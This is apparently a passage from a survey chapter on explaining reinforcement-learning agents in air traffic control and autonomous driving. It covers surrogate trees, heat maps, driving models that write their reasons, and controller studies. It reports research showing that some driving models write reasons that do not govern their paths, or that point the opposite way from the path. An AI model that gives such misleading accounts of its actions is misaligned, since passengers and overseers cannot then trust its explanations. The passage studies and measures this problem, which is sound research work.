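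The developer should therefore report fidelity in conflicts separately. One way to find the important situations is to look for critical states, which Vouros, describing work by Huang and colleagues, defines as states where some actions have a much higher Q-value than most others. But Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that never learned about a danger will give all its actions similar values, and this method will miss the situation. For aircraft, it is safer to calculate from their positions and speeds which pairs will get too close.

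The test also needs enough conflicts. If a tree agrees with the agent in all of 100 independent conflicts, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that they disagree in less than about 3% of conflicts. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 conflicts without a disagreement. If one situation in 100 is a conflict, the developer would have to record about 30,000 ordinary flight situations to get that many, so it is more sensible to set up the conflicts on purpose.

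A tree with high fidelity for each decision could still fly an aircraft unsafely. An aircraft that takes 20 minutes to cross a sector receives 100 decisions at 12-second intervals. If fidelity is 97.67% and disagreements are independent, the chance that the tree matches the agent on all 100 is 0.9767¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. Many of the disagreements might be harmless, but any of them can put the aircraft somewhere the agent would not have taken it. Guo and colleagues did not let the trees control aircraft, so their results don't show how much safety would be lost.

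### A forest of trees for flight delays

Flow managers have time to read much more than a controller does. Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) tested imitation on the flow managers' problem in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*. On 5 July 2019, existing measures in Spain delayed 1,204 flights and still left 99 overloads. Kravaris and colleagues gave each flight its own agent to set its ground delay, as in Valle and colleagues' prototype. In other versions, the agent could instead keep the flight at a lower level, or do both. A typical day has more than 6,000 flights, and all the agents share one network.

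Each agent's observations include the delay so far, the sectors the flight will cross, the overloads it will meet and its take-off time. A flight that avoids every overload earns a fixed reward minus a penalty for delay. A flight that enters overloaded sectors loses points in proportion to the time it spends in them.

To explain the choices, Kravaris and colleagues trained a forest, or group of trees, to predict the network's Q-value for each possible action. Training reduces the squared error

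½ × (Q − Q̂)²,

where Q is the network's value and Q̂ is the forest's prediction. A tree gains a new branch only when a statistical test finds enough evidence for it. In each situation, the forest's choice is the action with the highest predicted value.

Accurate predictions don't always give the right choice. Suppose the network values no delay at 5.0 and a five-minute delay at 4.9.

| | No delay | Five-minute delay | Choice |
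|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5.0 | 4.9 | No delay |
| Forest with large errors | 7.0 | 6.9 | No delay |
| Forest with small errors | 4.9 | 5.0 | Five-minute delay |

The forest with small errors makes the wrong choice, but this loses only 0.1 by the network's estimate. Reporting this loss alongside fidelity would show which disagreements are harmless and which are serious.

Kravaris and colleagues report that their explanations have high fidelity but can be very detailed and numerous. They also report that people find it hard to understand the system fully because thousands of flights affect one another. With the ten-minute steps that Valle and colleagues describe, a flight leaving at noon would go through 72 decisions. If noon were the average take-off time, 6,000 flights would produce 432,000 decisions in a day. Even if a simpler model copied every decision perfectly, a manager would still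 have to work out why a sector was overloaded, so Kravaris and colleagues added visual tools for exploring the plan as a whole.

A forest also loses much of a single tree's usefulness, because nobody can follow hundreds of branches whose results combine into one number. *XDQN* (2023) used a similar model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, to imitate a network on the same kind of flow management problem. The paper acknowledges that the combined structure is very difficult to explain, and instead calculates how much each input contributes to the predicted Q-value. These scores are much like those in the previous section, but they describe the copy rather than the original network.

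### Heat maps of a policy

A developer can also plot the agent's actions directly, without fitting a tree. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* for drones climbing and descending through layers of city airspace. Their simulation, also in BlueSky, had 188 aircraft per square kilometre. The agent chose an action every 1.5 seconds. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the right layer and −1 for an intrusion, which means coming within both 50 metres horizontally and 7.62 metres vertically of another drone.

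Groot and colleagues trained four versions of the agent with different controls. For each version, they mapped the agent's average action by colour. One axis showed the expected closest horizontal distance to another aircraft, and the other showed the time until that closest approach.

| The agent controls | Pattern on the map |
|---|---|
| Vertical speed | A sharp change at 50 metres, where a conflict begins |
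| Vertical and horizontal speed | Nearly constant vertical speed, reduced only as a last resort; action beyond 50 metres |
| Horizontal speed and heading | Speed and heading change together; action beyond 50 metres |
| All three | Milder actions with less structure |

The action beyond 50 metres suggested that some agents had learned to prevent conflicts. The other results support this. Groot and colleagues compared the agents with Modified Voltage Potential, a rule-based method that steers aircraft apart only once they are in conflict. When both methods could change only horizontal speed and heading, 0.33% of the agent's conflicts ended in an intrusion, compared with 0.15% for the rule-based method. But the agent had fewer intrusions overall, so it must have had fewer than half as many conflicts.

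The maps also revealed a probable fault. The agents that controlled only vertical speed, or all three motions, climbed and descended slowly even when no danger was near. This kept the drones between layers longer and led to more conflicts. Groot and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned to reduce intrusions per second instead of per manoeuvre, and suggest raising the discount factor to give later penalties more weight.

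A developer can read such a map quickly, but it shows only two of the agent's inputs, out of 54 in the version with all three controls. Averages can also mislead. If half the drones in one part of the map climbed at 5 metres a second and half stayed level, the map would show 2.5 metres a second, although none climbed at that rate. For heading, Groot and colleagues averaged the size of the turns because left and right turns nearly cancel out, so the map can't show which way a drone will turn.

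Groot and colleagues propose using the patterns to improve the rule-based method, for example by making it act before a conflict starts. The new rules would control the drones directly, so nobody would need to check whether they matched a network. The researchers have not tested such rules. The patterns also may not hold in ordinary traffic, because the cruising drones in the simulation never gave way.

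### A readable braking policy

In driving, the size of a tree depends heavily on the inputs it may test. Take an invented agent that brakes whenever stopping before an obstacle would require more than 4 m/s². At speed v, it starts to brake at a distance of

d = v² / (2 × 4) = v² / 8,

which is 112.5 metres at 30 m/s and 50 metres at 20 m/s.

An ordinary tree that can test only speed and distance has to replace this curve with steps. If it divides speeds up to 30 m/s into six equal bands, it needs five tests to find the band and six more for the distances. To be safe, each distance must be long enough for the fastest car in the band. At 26 m/s, the agent would start braking 84.5 metres from the obstacle, but the tree would start at 112.5 metres, about a second earlier. Doubling the number of bands would reduce this difference but require 23 tests instead of 11.

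If the developer supplies the required braking as an input, a tree with one test reproduces the agent exactly. A driver could learn the rule before the journey: "The car brakes when gentle braking would no longer be enough." That sentence takes less than three seconds to read, compared with about 11 seconds for the tree with 11 tests. An engineer could also use the rule as the policy instead of the network.

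A real car has to handle several road users at once. If a neural network estimates their speeds and distances from camera images, the tree makes only the last part of the decision readable. A perfect braking rule would not have helped in Tempe while the software still placed the pedestrian's path outside the car's lane. Published demonstrations have often avoided such complications. Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 and, according to a summary by Hickling and colleagues, found that the explanation methods were shown on simple models or did not scale up.

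### Replacing the network or describing it

A developer who has a good tree should check whether the network is still needed. The tree and the network should each control the same simulated traffic and conflicts, and the developer should decide beforehand how much worse the tree may perform. An extra minute of delay might be acceptable for a policy that people can read, but more collisions would not be. If the tree stays within the limits, it should replace the network. The conditions at its branches then determine the actions taken, so Rudin's objection that a copy can be wrong about the original no longer applies.

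A tree that falls short can still describe the network to people who have time to check it. An instructor can use the tree to show controllers roughly when the agent turns aircraft, before they work with the agent. Developers can concentrate their tests near the tree's thresholds, where the agent's action is likely to change. They can also investigate odd branches, such as one that depends on the destination of a distant aircraft. They then have to test the same situations on the agent itself, because a fault in the tree may not exist in the network, and a flawless tree does not prove that the network is safe.

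During live traffic, the system could compare the tree's action with the agent's and hide the tree's explanation whenever they differ. This takes almost no time and prevents the most obvious errors, although the tree and the agent may still choose the same action for different reasons. For the tree with 99.4% fidelity, the controller would see an explanation in every ordinary situation but in only 40 of the 100 conflicts.

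## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Shapley values and stand-in trees come from separate programs that a developer runs on a finished agent. Some driving models from 2025 and 2026, called vision-language-action models, produce explanations themselves. They take in camera images, write something like "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", and output a path for the car. Anyone can read such a sentence without training. It is a faithful explanation only if the pedestrian made the car slow down, though it looks like the agent's own reason either way.

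### Words before, alongside or after the path

How much a sentence can reveal about the cause of an action depends partly on when the model produces it.

| Order | Could the words have affected the path? | What agreement between them shows |
|---|---|---|
| Words, then path | Yes, if the part that computes the path receives them | The words may have guided the path, or the images may have determined both |
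| Words alongside path | No | Both probably reflect the same reading of the scene |
| Path, then words | No | The words describe the path and may or may not name its cause |

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason first and passes it to the part that computes the path. OmniDrive, which learned from examples without reinforcement learning, computes its path independently of the words. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, left OmniDrive out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because editing its words could not have changed its path.

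Even when a model writes its reason before planning a path, the reason may have no effect on the path. Suppose the images alone lead the model both to write "slow down for the pedestrian" and to plan a slower path. The sentence and the path will agree every time, but deleting the sentence would not change the path. The sentence could even name the right cause, because the pedestrian led to both. A developer therefore has to test both whether the path depends on the words and whether the words name what mattered in the scene.

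### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. For 700,000 video segments, the data also include a written reason for the driver's decision. A labeller, either a person or a language model such as GPT-5, looks at the two seconds before the driver acted and lists what might have influenced the decision. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks the decision from a fixed list ("yield", "lane change") and writes a sentence linking it to the influences. Listing the influences first keeps the reason from citing anything that happened later. The model learns to write such a reason before it acts, but the reasons it learns from are labellers' guesses, because nobody asked the drivers.

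The model has two parts. A language model receives the images and the car's recent motion and writes the reason. A second network, the action expert, takes the language model's internal state and outputs acceleration and curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives a path 6.4 seconds long. That internal state covers the images and the motion as well as the words, so the action expert can compute a path without using the words.

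After training on examples, Nvidia used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

- The driving reward favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky motion.
- The reasoning reward is a grade from 0 to 5. Another language model gives it after comparing the written reason with the labeller's.
- The agreement reward is 1 or 0. A program translates the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives 1 only if both the speed and the steering match the words.

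For each scene, the model produces several attempts. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. The table below shows an invented example at a stop sign. The example leaves out the driving reward and divides the grade by 5.

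| Words | Path | Grade | Agreement | A, grade only | A, grade and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow for the stop sign" | Slows | 1.0 | 1 | +0.35 | +0.6 |
| "Slow for the stop sign" | Keeps speed | 1.0 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.4 |
| "Keep speed, road clear" | Keeps speed | 0.0 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.4 |
| "Slow for the car ahead" | Slows | 0.6 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.2 |

If the grade is the only reward, training encourages the second attempt as much as the first, even though the car drives through the stop sign in the second. The agreement reward corrects this. But because the program checks only the manoeuvre and not its cause, the agreement reward also makes the fourth attempt more likely, in which the car does the right thing and the sentence gives the wrong reason.

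Nvidia measured the effect on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. Path error here is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
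| Plus reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row should worry anyone who judges these models by reading their output, because the reasons got much better while the car followed them less often. The agreement reward more than reversed this drop, but the 0.85 score comes from the developer, who also rewarded the model for the property being scored. The score also does not show whether the model derived the path from the words or derived both from the images.

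### Forty tokens in 70 milliseconds

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nvidia timed Alpamayo-R1 on one of its workstation graphics cards.

| Output | Time for the reason | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | None | 29 ms |
| Reason of 40 tokens, then path | 70 ms | 99 ms |
| Same reason, with the path also written token by token | 70 ms | 312 ms |

Each token of the reason takes 1.75 milliseconds. Nvidia gives 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, so on this hardware a 41st token would push the total time past the limit.

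A short code for the action would be faster than a full reason. If it took five tokens, the total would be about 38 milliseconds. Nvidia trained versions of the model that output only simple actions before the path, and compared their accuracy but not their speed. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.994 m from the human driver's path when the model output no words, 0.928 m with the code and 0.868 m with the full reason. The code achieved about half of the improvement and would take roughly an eighth of the extra time. But it states the action without the cause, so it explains much less.

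The model can easily generate the sentence within the 1.1 seconds of the motorway example, but a person cannot read it in that time. Its 40 tokens are about 30 words, which take seven and a half seconds to read at four words a second.

Some developers avoid the delay by keeping the intermediate reasoning in the network's hidden states. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, asks how anyone could then verify that the model keeps the benefits of written reasoning. A similar question applies to Nvidia's whole Alpamayo family, which the company's product page *LLM Info*, last updated in August 2026, describes as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers use them to train smaller models for cars. The R1 paper, however, had reported road tests of that model in a city. If a smaller model copies only the teacher's driving paths, the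 teacher's written reasons do not explain what the smaller model does.

### Whether the words improve the driving

If models drive better when they write reasons, the words might be doing some of the work. Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that output only paths, in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. (The product page gives the paper's 35% reduction as a fall in close encounters, but in the paper it refers to leaving the road.)

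Independent researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore found no benefit. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 recorded driving scenes, then had each version drive for three seconds in simulation.

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, car's motion and route, with written reasons | 92.38 |
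| Same inputs, no reasons | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only, no images or reasons | 92.54 |
| Images and reasons, no motion or route | 79.19 |
| All inputs and reasons, plus reinforcement learning | 91.74 |

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the first version's written reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. They conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and do not drive the planning.

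The third row limits how widely that conclusion applies. A model without visual input can match the others only if continuing the car's current motion is nearly always good enough, and stated reasons have little chance to improve driving in such a test. Nvidia's gain was largest in difficult scenes, where path error fell by about 12%, compared with about 5% in ordinary scenes.

Song and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning fails to restore the link between reasons and plans. But they rewarded position, speed and correct format, not agreement between the stated reasons and the planned path. Their experiment shows that rewarding good driving doesn't create the link by itself, but it doesn't test the remedy Nvidia used.

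For the model trained with reinforcement learning, they mirrored the record of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for going in one direction but planned a path in the other, so a passenger reading the explanation would have been misled about where the car was going.

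### Changing the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues edited reasons in four finished models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and two models from other groups, AutoVLA and ORION. They report that the released version of R1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, although 1.5 and the version of R1 in Nvidia's paper were. The results for 1.5 are therefore the most relevant to agents trained by reward.

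They kept the images fixed, changed the model's own sentence and measured how far the path moved on average. Any rewording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

For scale, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for the three models they tested on Nvidia's driving scenes.

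| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's planned path depended more on the presence of text than on its content. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason had almost no effect on its planned path, but a contradictory reason moved the path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

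These movements are small for a changed decision. A car at 10 m/s travels 64 m in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed, but stops after 25 m if it brakes at 2 m/s². If a model fully followed an edit from "stop" to "continue", the end of its path would therefore move by 39 m. Alpamayo-1.5's moved by about 2 m on average. However, many of the edits concerned smaller manoeuvres, and the average does not show whether a few paths moved a lot or all of them moved a little.

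A weak response to the sentence is also partly desirable. If the sentence wrongly said that the road was clear, a car that relied entirely on it would hit the pedestrian in front of its cameras. But a sentence that has little effect on the driving is less useful as an explanation of it, even when the sentence is correct.

Reinforcement learning may not explain why Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly than the earlier model to the content of its words. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nvidia's product page also lists a newer language model in 1.5 and a new ability to follow written navigation instructions. That ability could itself make the model's path more sensitive to text.

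Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. When a model's stated reason required it to go left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, Nvidia's scenes | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's scenes | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's scenes | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For both Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues found that the stated direction predicted which side the car ended up on no better than chance. Nvidia's agreement score of 0.83 to 0.85 comes from different models and a different measure. Its program compares the words with the car's movements along the path, while Manalu and colleagues used only the end point. Alpamayo's reasons often include a "nudge", which Nvidia defines as a temporary shift to give an obstacle more room. A car that nudged left as stated could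 be back in the middle of its lane 6.4 seconds later, or to the right of its starting line if the road bends. The end-point test therefore probably understates the agreement, though by how much is unknown. Repeating it with the largest sideways shift within the lane would show whether it does, and by how much.

A model's stated reasons can match its driving without determining it. AutoVLA's reasons matched its direction in 89% of cases, yet changing those reasons hardly changed its path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the stated reason and the turn.

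### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons depend on the scene by erasing the object the model had named, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image in which it appeared. They then reran Alpamayo-1.5 on 157 such cases, R1 on 164 and AutoVLA on 104. None of the new reasons treated the erased object as present. In this test, the reasons responded to changes in the scene better than the saliency maps in Amidar, which hardly changed when the enemies moved.

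The planned paths did not always change when the stated reasons did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned nearly the same path as before. The truck therefore probably had little to do with the original path. Manalu and colleagues do not report the number of such cases.

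Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), whose team includes staff of the chip maker Renesas, changed the scene in words instead. In *CausalDriveBench*, they asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model on which Nvidia built Alpamayo-1.5, reached 70.6%. Some of that gap may be due to formatting, because the test counted any answer it could not parse as wrong. Chembu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the rewards used in driving training. Models lost the most accuracy when the reward tied their reasoning to recorded paths, and the least when it graded their answers separately.

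They also report that skill at these questions is unrelated to the accuracy of the planned path across the 13 models, with a correlation of −0.1. This is weak evidence, because with so few models the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and +0.5. When they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, its path stayed the same, but this is also weak evidence because they tested only one scene. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues found a small effect.

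Nvidia also trained its latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with reinforcement learning. The model has 34 billion parameters, and its weights came out in August 2026. Nvidia reports that it scores 0.433 on a benchmark of reasoning quality, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo-1.5. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the car acts on the model's stated reasons, and the published tests of faithfulness cover only the model's predecessors.

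### Language models in air traffic control

Work on air traffic is less advanced. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), researchers have mostly used language models to support other systems. In one design, a conventional program computes safe solutions to a conflict, and the language model only filters or ranks them by the controller's preferences. The paper trains language models to keep small drones apart, using simulated examples and a method that teaches the models to favour preferred answers. The method is related to reinforcement learning, but the training aims for consistent decisions rather than free-form reasoning.

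*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers, using written prompts and no reinforcement learning for the task. The best set-up scored 0.31 out of 1 for how closely its wording matched a human controller's. Showing the models a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like controllers but did not improve their scores from automated judges. The paper concludes that the models often sound right without making correct decisions, and recommends keeping them out of the control loop. A reason shown beside a suggested turn could also sound right when the turn is wrong, and controllers might accept it because they are used to trusting standard phraseology.

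Testing a model's stated reasons would be easier in air traffic control than in driving. Manalu and colleagues had to mask objects in thousands of video frames, using outlines checked by hand. If an air traffic agent observes positions and speeds rather than images, a developer can delete the flight named in the agent's reason from the simulation.

An agent would have time to do this during operation. At 1.75 milliseconds a token, it could write 1,000 tokens in under two seconds, then plan again with the named flight removed and with the reason reversed. An agent like the one Valle and colleagues tested, which receives new data every 30 seconds, could finish all of this between updates. The display could then leave out any reason that did not affect the turn.

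## What controllers and drivers do with explanations

Besides being faithful, an explanation has to improve how people use the agent. Experiments on this often conflate four outcomes: people may like the explanation, trust the agent more, understand it better, or get better at accepting its good actions and rejecting its bad ones. Only the last directly makes traffic safer, and it is the hardest to measure because researchers have to know which actions were bad.

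### Accepting more is not deciding better

Suppose a controller receives 100 suggested turns, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The table compares three displays, with invented numbers.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good turns accepted, of 90 | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Bad turns accepted, of 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| All turns accepted | 85 | 97 | 86 |
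| Correct decisions | 85 | 89 | 94 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance the most. It also raises the number of correct decisions, because good turns are so common, but the controller accepts nine bad turns instead of five. The informative explanation hardly changes acceptance overall, but it reduces the number of bad turns accepted from five to one. An experiment therefore has to report acceptance of good and bad advice separately.

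Understanding can mean that people correctly predict an agent's next action or only that they feel they understand it. Greater trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In a dissertation on reinforcement learning agents, Huber ran three user studies that measured understanding, appropriate trust and satisfaction separately. Most work on controllers and drivers distinguishes these measures less carefully.

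### TAPAS: a day of flight delays

Valle and colleagues built their two reinforcement learning prototypes, for flow management and conflict resolution, in the European research project TAPAS (Towards an Automated and Explainable Air Traffic Management System). They tried both with Spanish operational staff at three levels of automation, which come from Europe's air traffic master plan and do not match the SAE levels for cars. At level 1, people work much as they do today, with some support. At level 2, the system proposes a solution and a person decides whether to use it. At level 3, the system carries out its solution and the person monitors it.

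The flow management trial lasted three days, the first for training. It used traffic around Madrid from some of the busiest days of 2019, which the developers had kept out of the agents' training data. The managers had two screens. The first showed the demand in each sector and let them create delays and preview the effects. The second showed the agents' plan and the reasons for it. For a selected flight and time step, a decision tree that imitated the agent listed the factors that favoured the delay the agent had chosen and those that favoured a different one. Managers could also compare plans and replay how one had developed.

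The managers said the second screen helped them keep track of the situation and the explanations were appropriate, although sometimes hard to access. They said they would not consult the step-by-step account during normal work, but thought it would probably be useful in training and certification. They asked instead for the plan's effect on each sector and totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected.

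That request makes sense because a manager at level 2 had to accept or reject a whole plan, which might deal with overloads in several sectors at once, while each tree explained only one flight. Knowing why one flight should wait ten minutes did not show managers whether the plan was good. They also wanted a guarantee that the agents favoured no airline or country. No explanation of a single flight can provide that, but comparing average delays between airlines would at least reveal large differences.

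They considered level 3 feasible without many explanations, as long as the system proved effective, as CASA has.

### TAPAS: conflicts above Madrid

Several months later, controllers tried the conflict resolution prototype in two sectors above 34,500 feet, one sector at a time. Valle and colleagues replayed traffic from three days in the summer of 2019, and a member of the team acted as the pilots. The controllers worked without the planning colleague who normally supports them. The prototype covered the next ten minutes of traffic and updated every 30 seconds. The controllers knew the airspace, but it was new to the prototype, which had been trained on traffic in the Barcelona sectors.

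For each conflict, the display showed which aircraft were involved, at what height, when and how close they would come, how severe the conflict was, and whether an earlier instruction had caused it. Below that, it ranked the possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict. Valle and colleagues deliberately left out how the agent had arrived at these instructions, because they expected controllers to have little time and to find the solutions self-explanatory.

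The controllers learned to use the display quickly. The team first put it on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because they did not have to look away from the traffic. A drawing of the conflicting paths added nothing to what the radar already showed. The only fields they wanted were the flights involved, the time left, the closest distance, the best solution and the point at which the aircraft should return to its planned route. They also wanted the agent to follow ordinary practice, for example by choosing a descent for a flight that was due to descend anyway.

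Valle and colleagues conclude from this trial that controllers need little or no further explanation. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the controllers were giving an opinion on explanations that the display did not offer. The controllers' preference for reliable solutions and a preview of the effects is better supported, since the flow managers, who did have explanations, said much the same.

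When controllers disagreed with the agent's solution, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. This is sensible when the agent's solution and the controller's own are both safe, but less so when the controller has noticed that the agent's turn will cause trouble later. Valle and colleagues do not report how often each situation occurred.

In some level 3 runs, the prototype was set to malfunction. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves, which Valle and colleagues say they expected from well-trained staff. They do not report how many of these runs there were or how long the controllers took to notice. If there were ten such runs, controllers could still miss up to 26% of such malfunctions, at 95% confidence. People testing a new system for three days are also likely to watch it more closely than people who have worked with it for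 a year.

The trials relied on questionnaires, debriefings and observers who watched the users work. Valle and colleagues do not report how many people took part, or any comparison group that handled the same traffic without explanations. TAPAS is therefore good evidence of what experienced staff say they want, but it cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions.

SESAR JU's *TAPAS*, the project's official summary, seems to contradict the paper by stating that controllers need a deeper understanding of the system's solutions than operators whose work is not safety-critical. Both statements can be true if controllers acquire that understanding beforehand. Valle and colleagues found that users appreciated explanations during training but hardly looked at them again once they understood the approach.

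Cordero, who co-wrote the paper, told the European Commission that beyond a certain point explanations become too complex to add value, and users simply have to trust the underlying logic. But a controller is unlikely to spot a mistake in a solution too complex to explain, so testing or a separate safeguard has to justify trusting it.

### Advice in a controller's own style

Another European project, MAHALO, varied the explanations and compared the results. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and could analyse data from 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they worked with an automated assistant that did the routine tasks and suggested a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict.

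| Advice | Where it came from | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions | No |
| Group | A neural network that learned from many controllers' solutions | No |
| Optimised | An agent rewarded for keeping aircraft apart with little detour | Yes |

The optimised agent adjusted the settings of Modified Voltage Potential, the rule-based method that Groot and colleagues used for comparison. Each type of advice came with three levels of detail. The simplest display showed only the suggested heading, the next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also added text that included the distance the advice was meant to keep between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

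Controllers in Sweden favoured advice in their own style. In one scenario, they agreed more with personal advice than with group advice, and responded to it faster. In the other, they agreed more with both personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In Italy, however, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one of the scenarios.

Westin and colleagues suggest that this was because the optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the scenario, with a turn of around 15 degrees and a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target separation of more than 10 nautical miles, twice the required minimum. The personal advice also had a weak basis, because each controller had solved each type of conflict only six times and most did not solve it the same way every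 time.

The extra information did not significantly affect any measure overall, though controllers tended to accept the advice less often. Westin and colleagues explain that the text made it easier for controllers to see when the advice aimed for a different separation from the one they preferred. They split the controllers at each site into halves by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median controller in the closer half left the planned separation unchanged, while the median in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

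They made this split after seeing the data, and compared the two halves on seven measures in four scenarios at three levels of information, for a total of 84 comparisons. Chance alone should make about four of them significant. Eleven were significant, so the pattern is probably partly real, but any one of these results could be a fluke.

If the explanation is right, the text worked as it should by helping controllers notice a disagreement and act on it, even though acceptance fell. The experiment can't show whether they were right to act, because it varied how well the advice suited them, not whether it was safe. The Italian controllers could change the advice but had no button to reject it. The simulator paused while they gave their ratings, and each scenario had only one conflict, so they were under much less pressure than in a busy sector.

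Acceptance was already known to be a poor measure of the quality of advice, because controllers do not always judge advice on its merits alone. In MUFASA, an earlier project, 16 controllers unknowingly received their own earlier solutions as automated advice. They accepted these more often and faster than other advice, but sometimes rejected them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* examined, with 14 controllers, whether these rejections came from inconsistent problem-solving, a bias against automation or the way the display presented the solution.

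### When controllers want a reason

ARTIMATION, a third European project, compared a plain suggestion with two richer displays. One coloured the good and bad solutions the algorithm had explored. The other added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and advice on what to do if the controller waited. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the air traffic controllers (ATCOs) preferred the plain suggestion. The project also used LIME, SHAP and a similar method to explain predicted take-off delays. Controllers complained that none of the three showed why the highlighted factors mattered for their work.

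Fennedy and colleagues therefore asked eight controllers from four countries whether they wanted explanations at all. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system suggested turning one aircraft and changing the height of another. They then considered 11 situations, including the seven below.

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
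| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Two similar conflicts receive different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting a system they have little experience with | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8, on request |

Demand for explanations was highest for reports and supervisors, the two purposes that the controllers ranked as least important. They ranked ensuring safety first, but with only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

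Controllers were evenly split on whether an explanation is useful when they disagree with the advice, the case where it could stop them from overriding a good action. One saw no use for a reason after rejecting the advice, while another thought it could change the decision completely. People understandably show little interest in explanations when they agree with the advice, but a controller and an agent can agree because both have overlooked the same third aircraft.

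Several controllers wanted to choose when to see an explanation. One proposed a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic, and another wanted any explanation at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. However, they were describing an imagined system, and people might use a real one differently.

### The TU Wien study

In the TU Wien thesis *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested three types of explanation for reinforcement learning agents. The first used SHAP to mark the aircraft that most influenced a decision. The second mapped where the agent switches from one action to another. The third used readable rules within the agent to show whether it was following its route or avoiding another aircraft.

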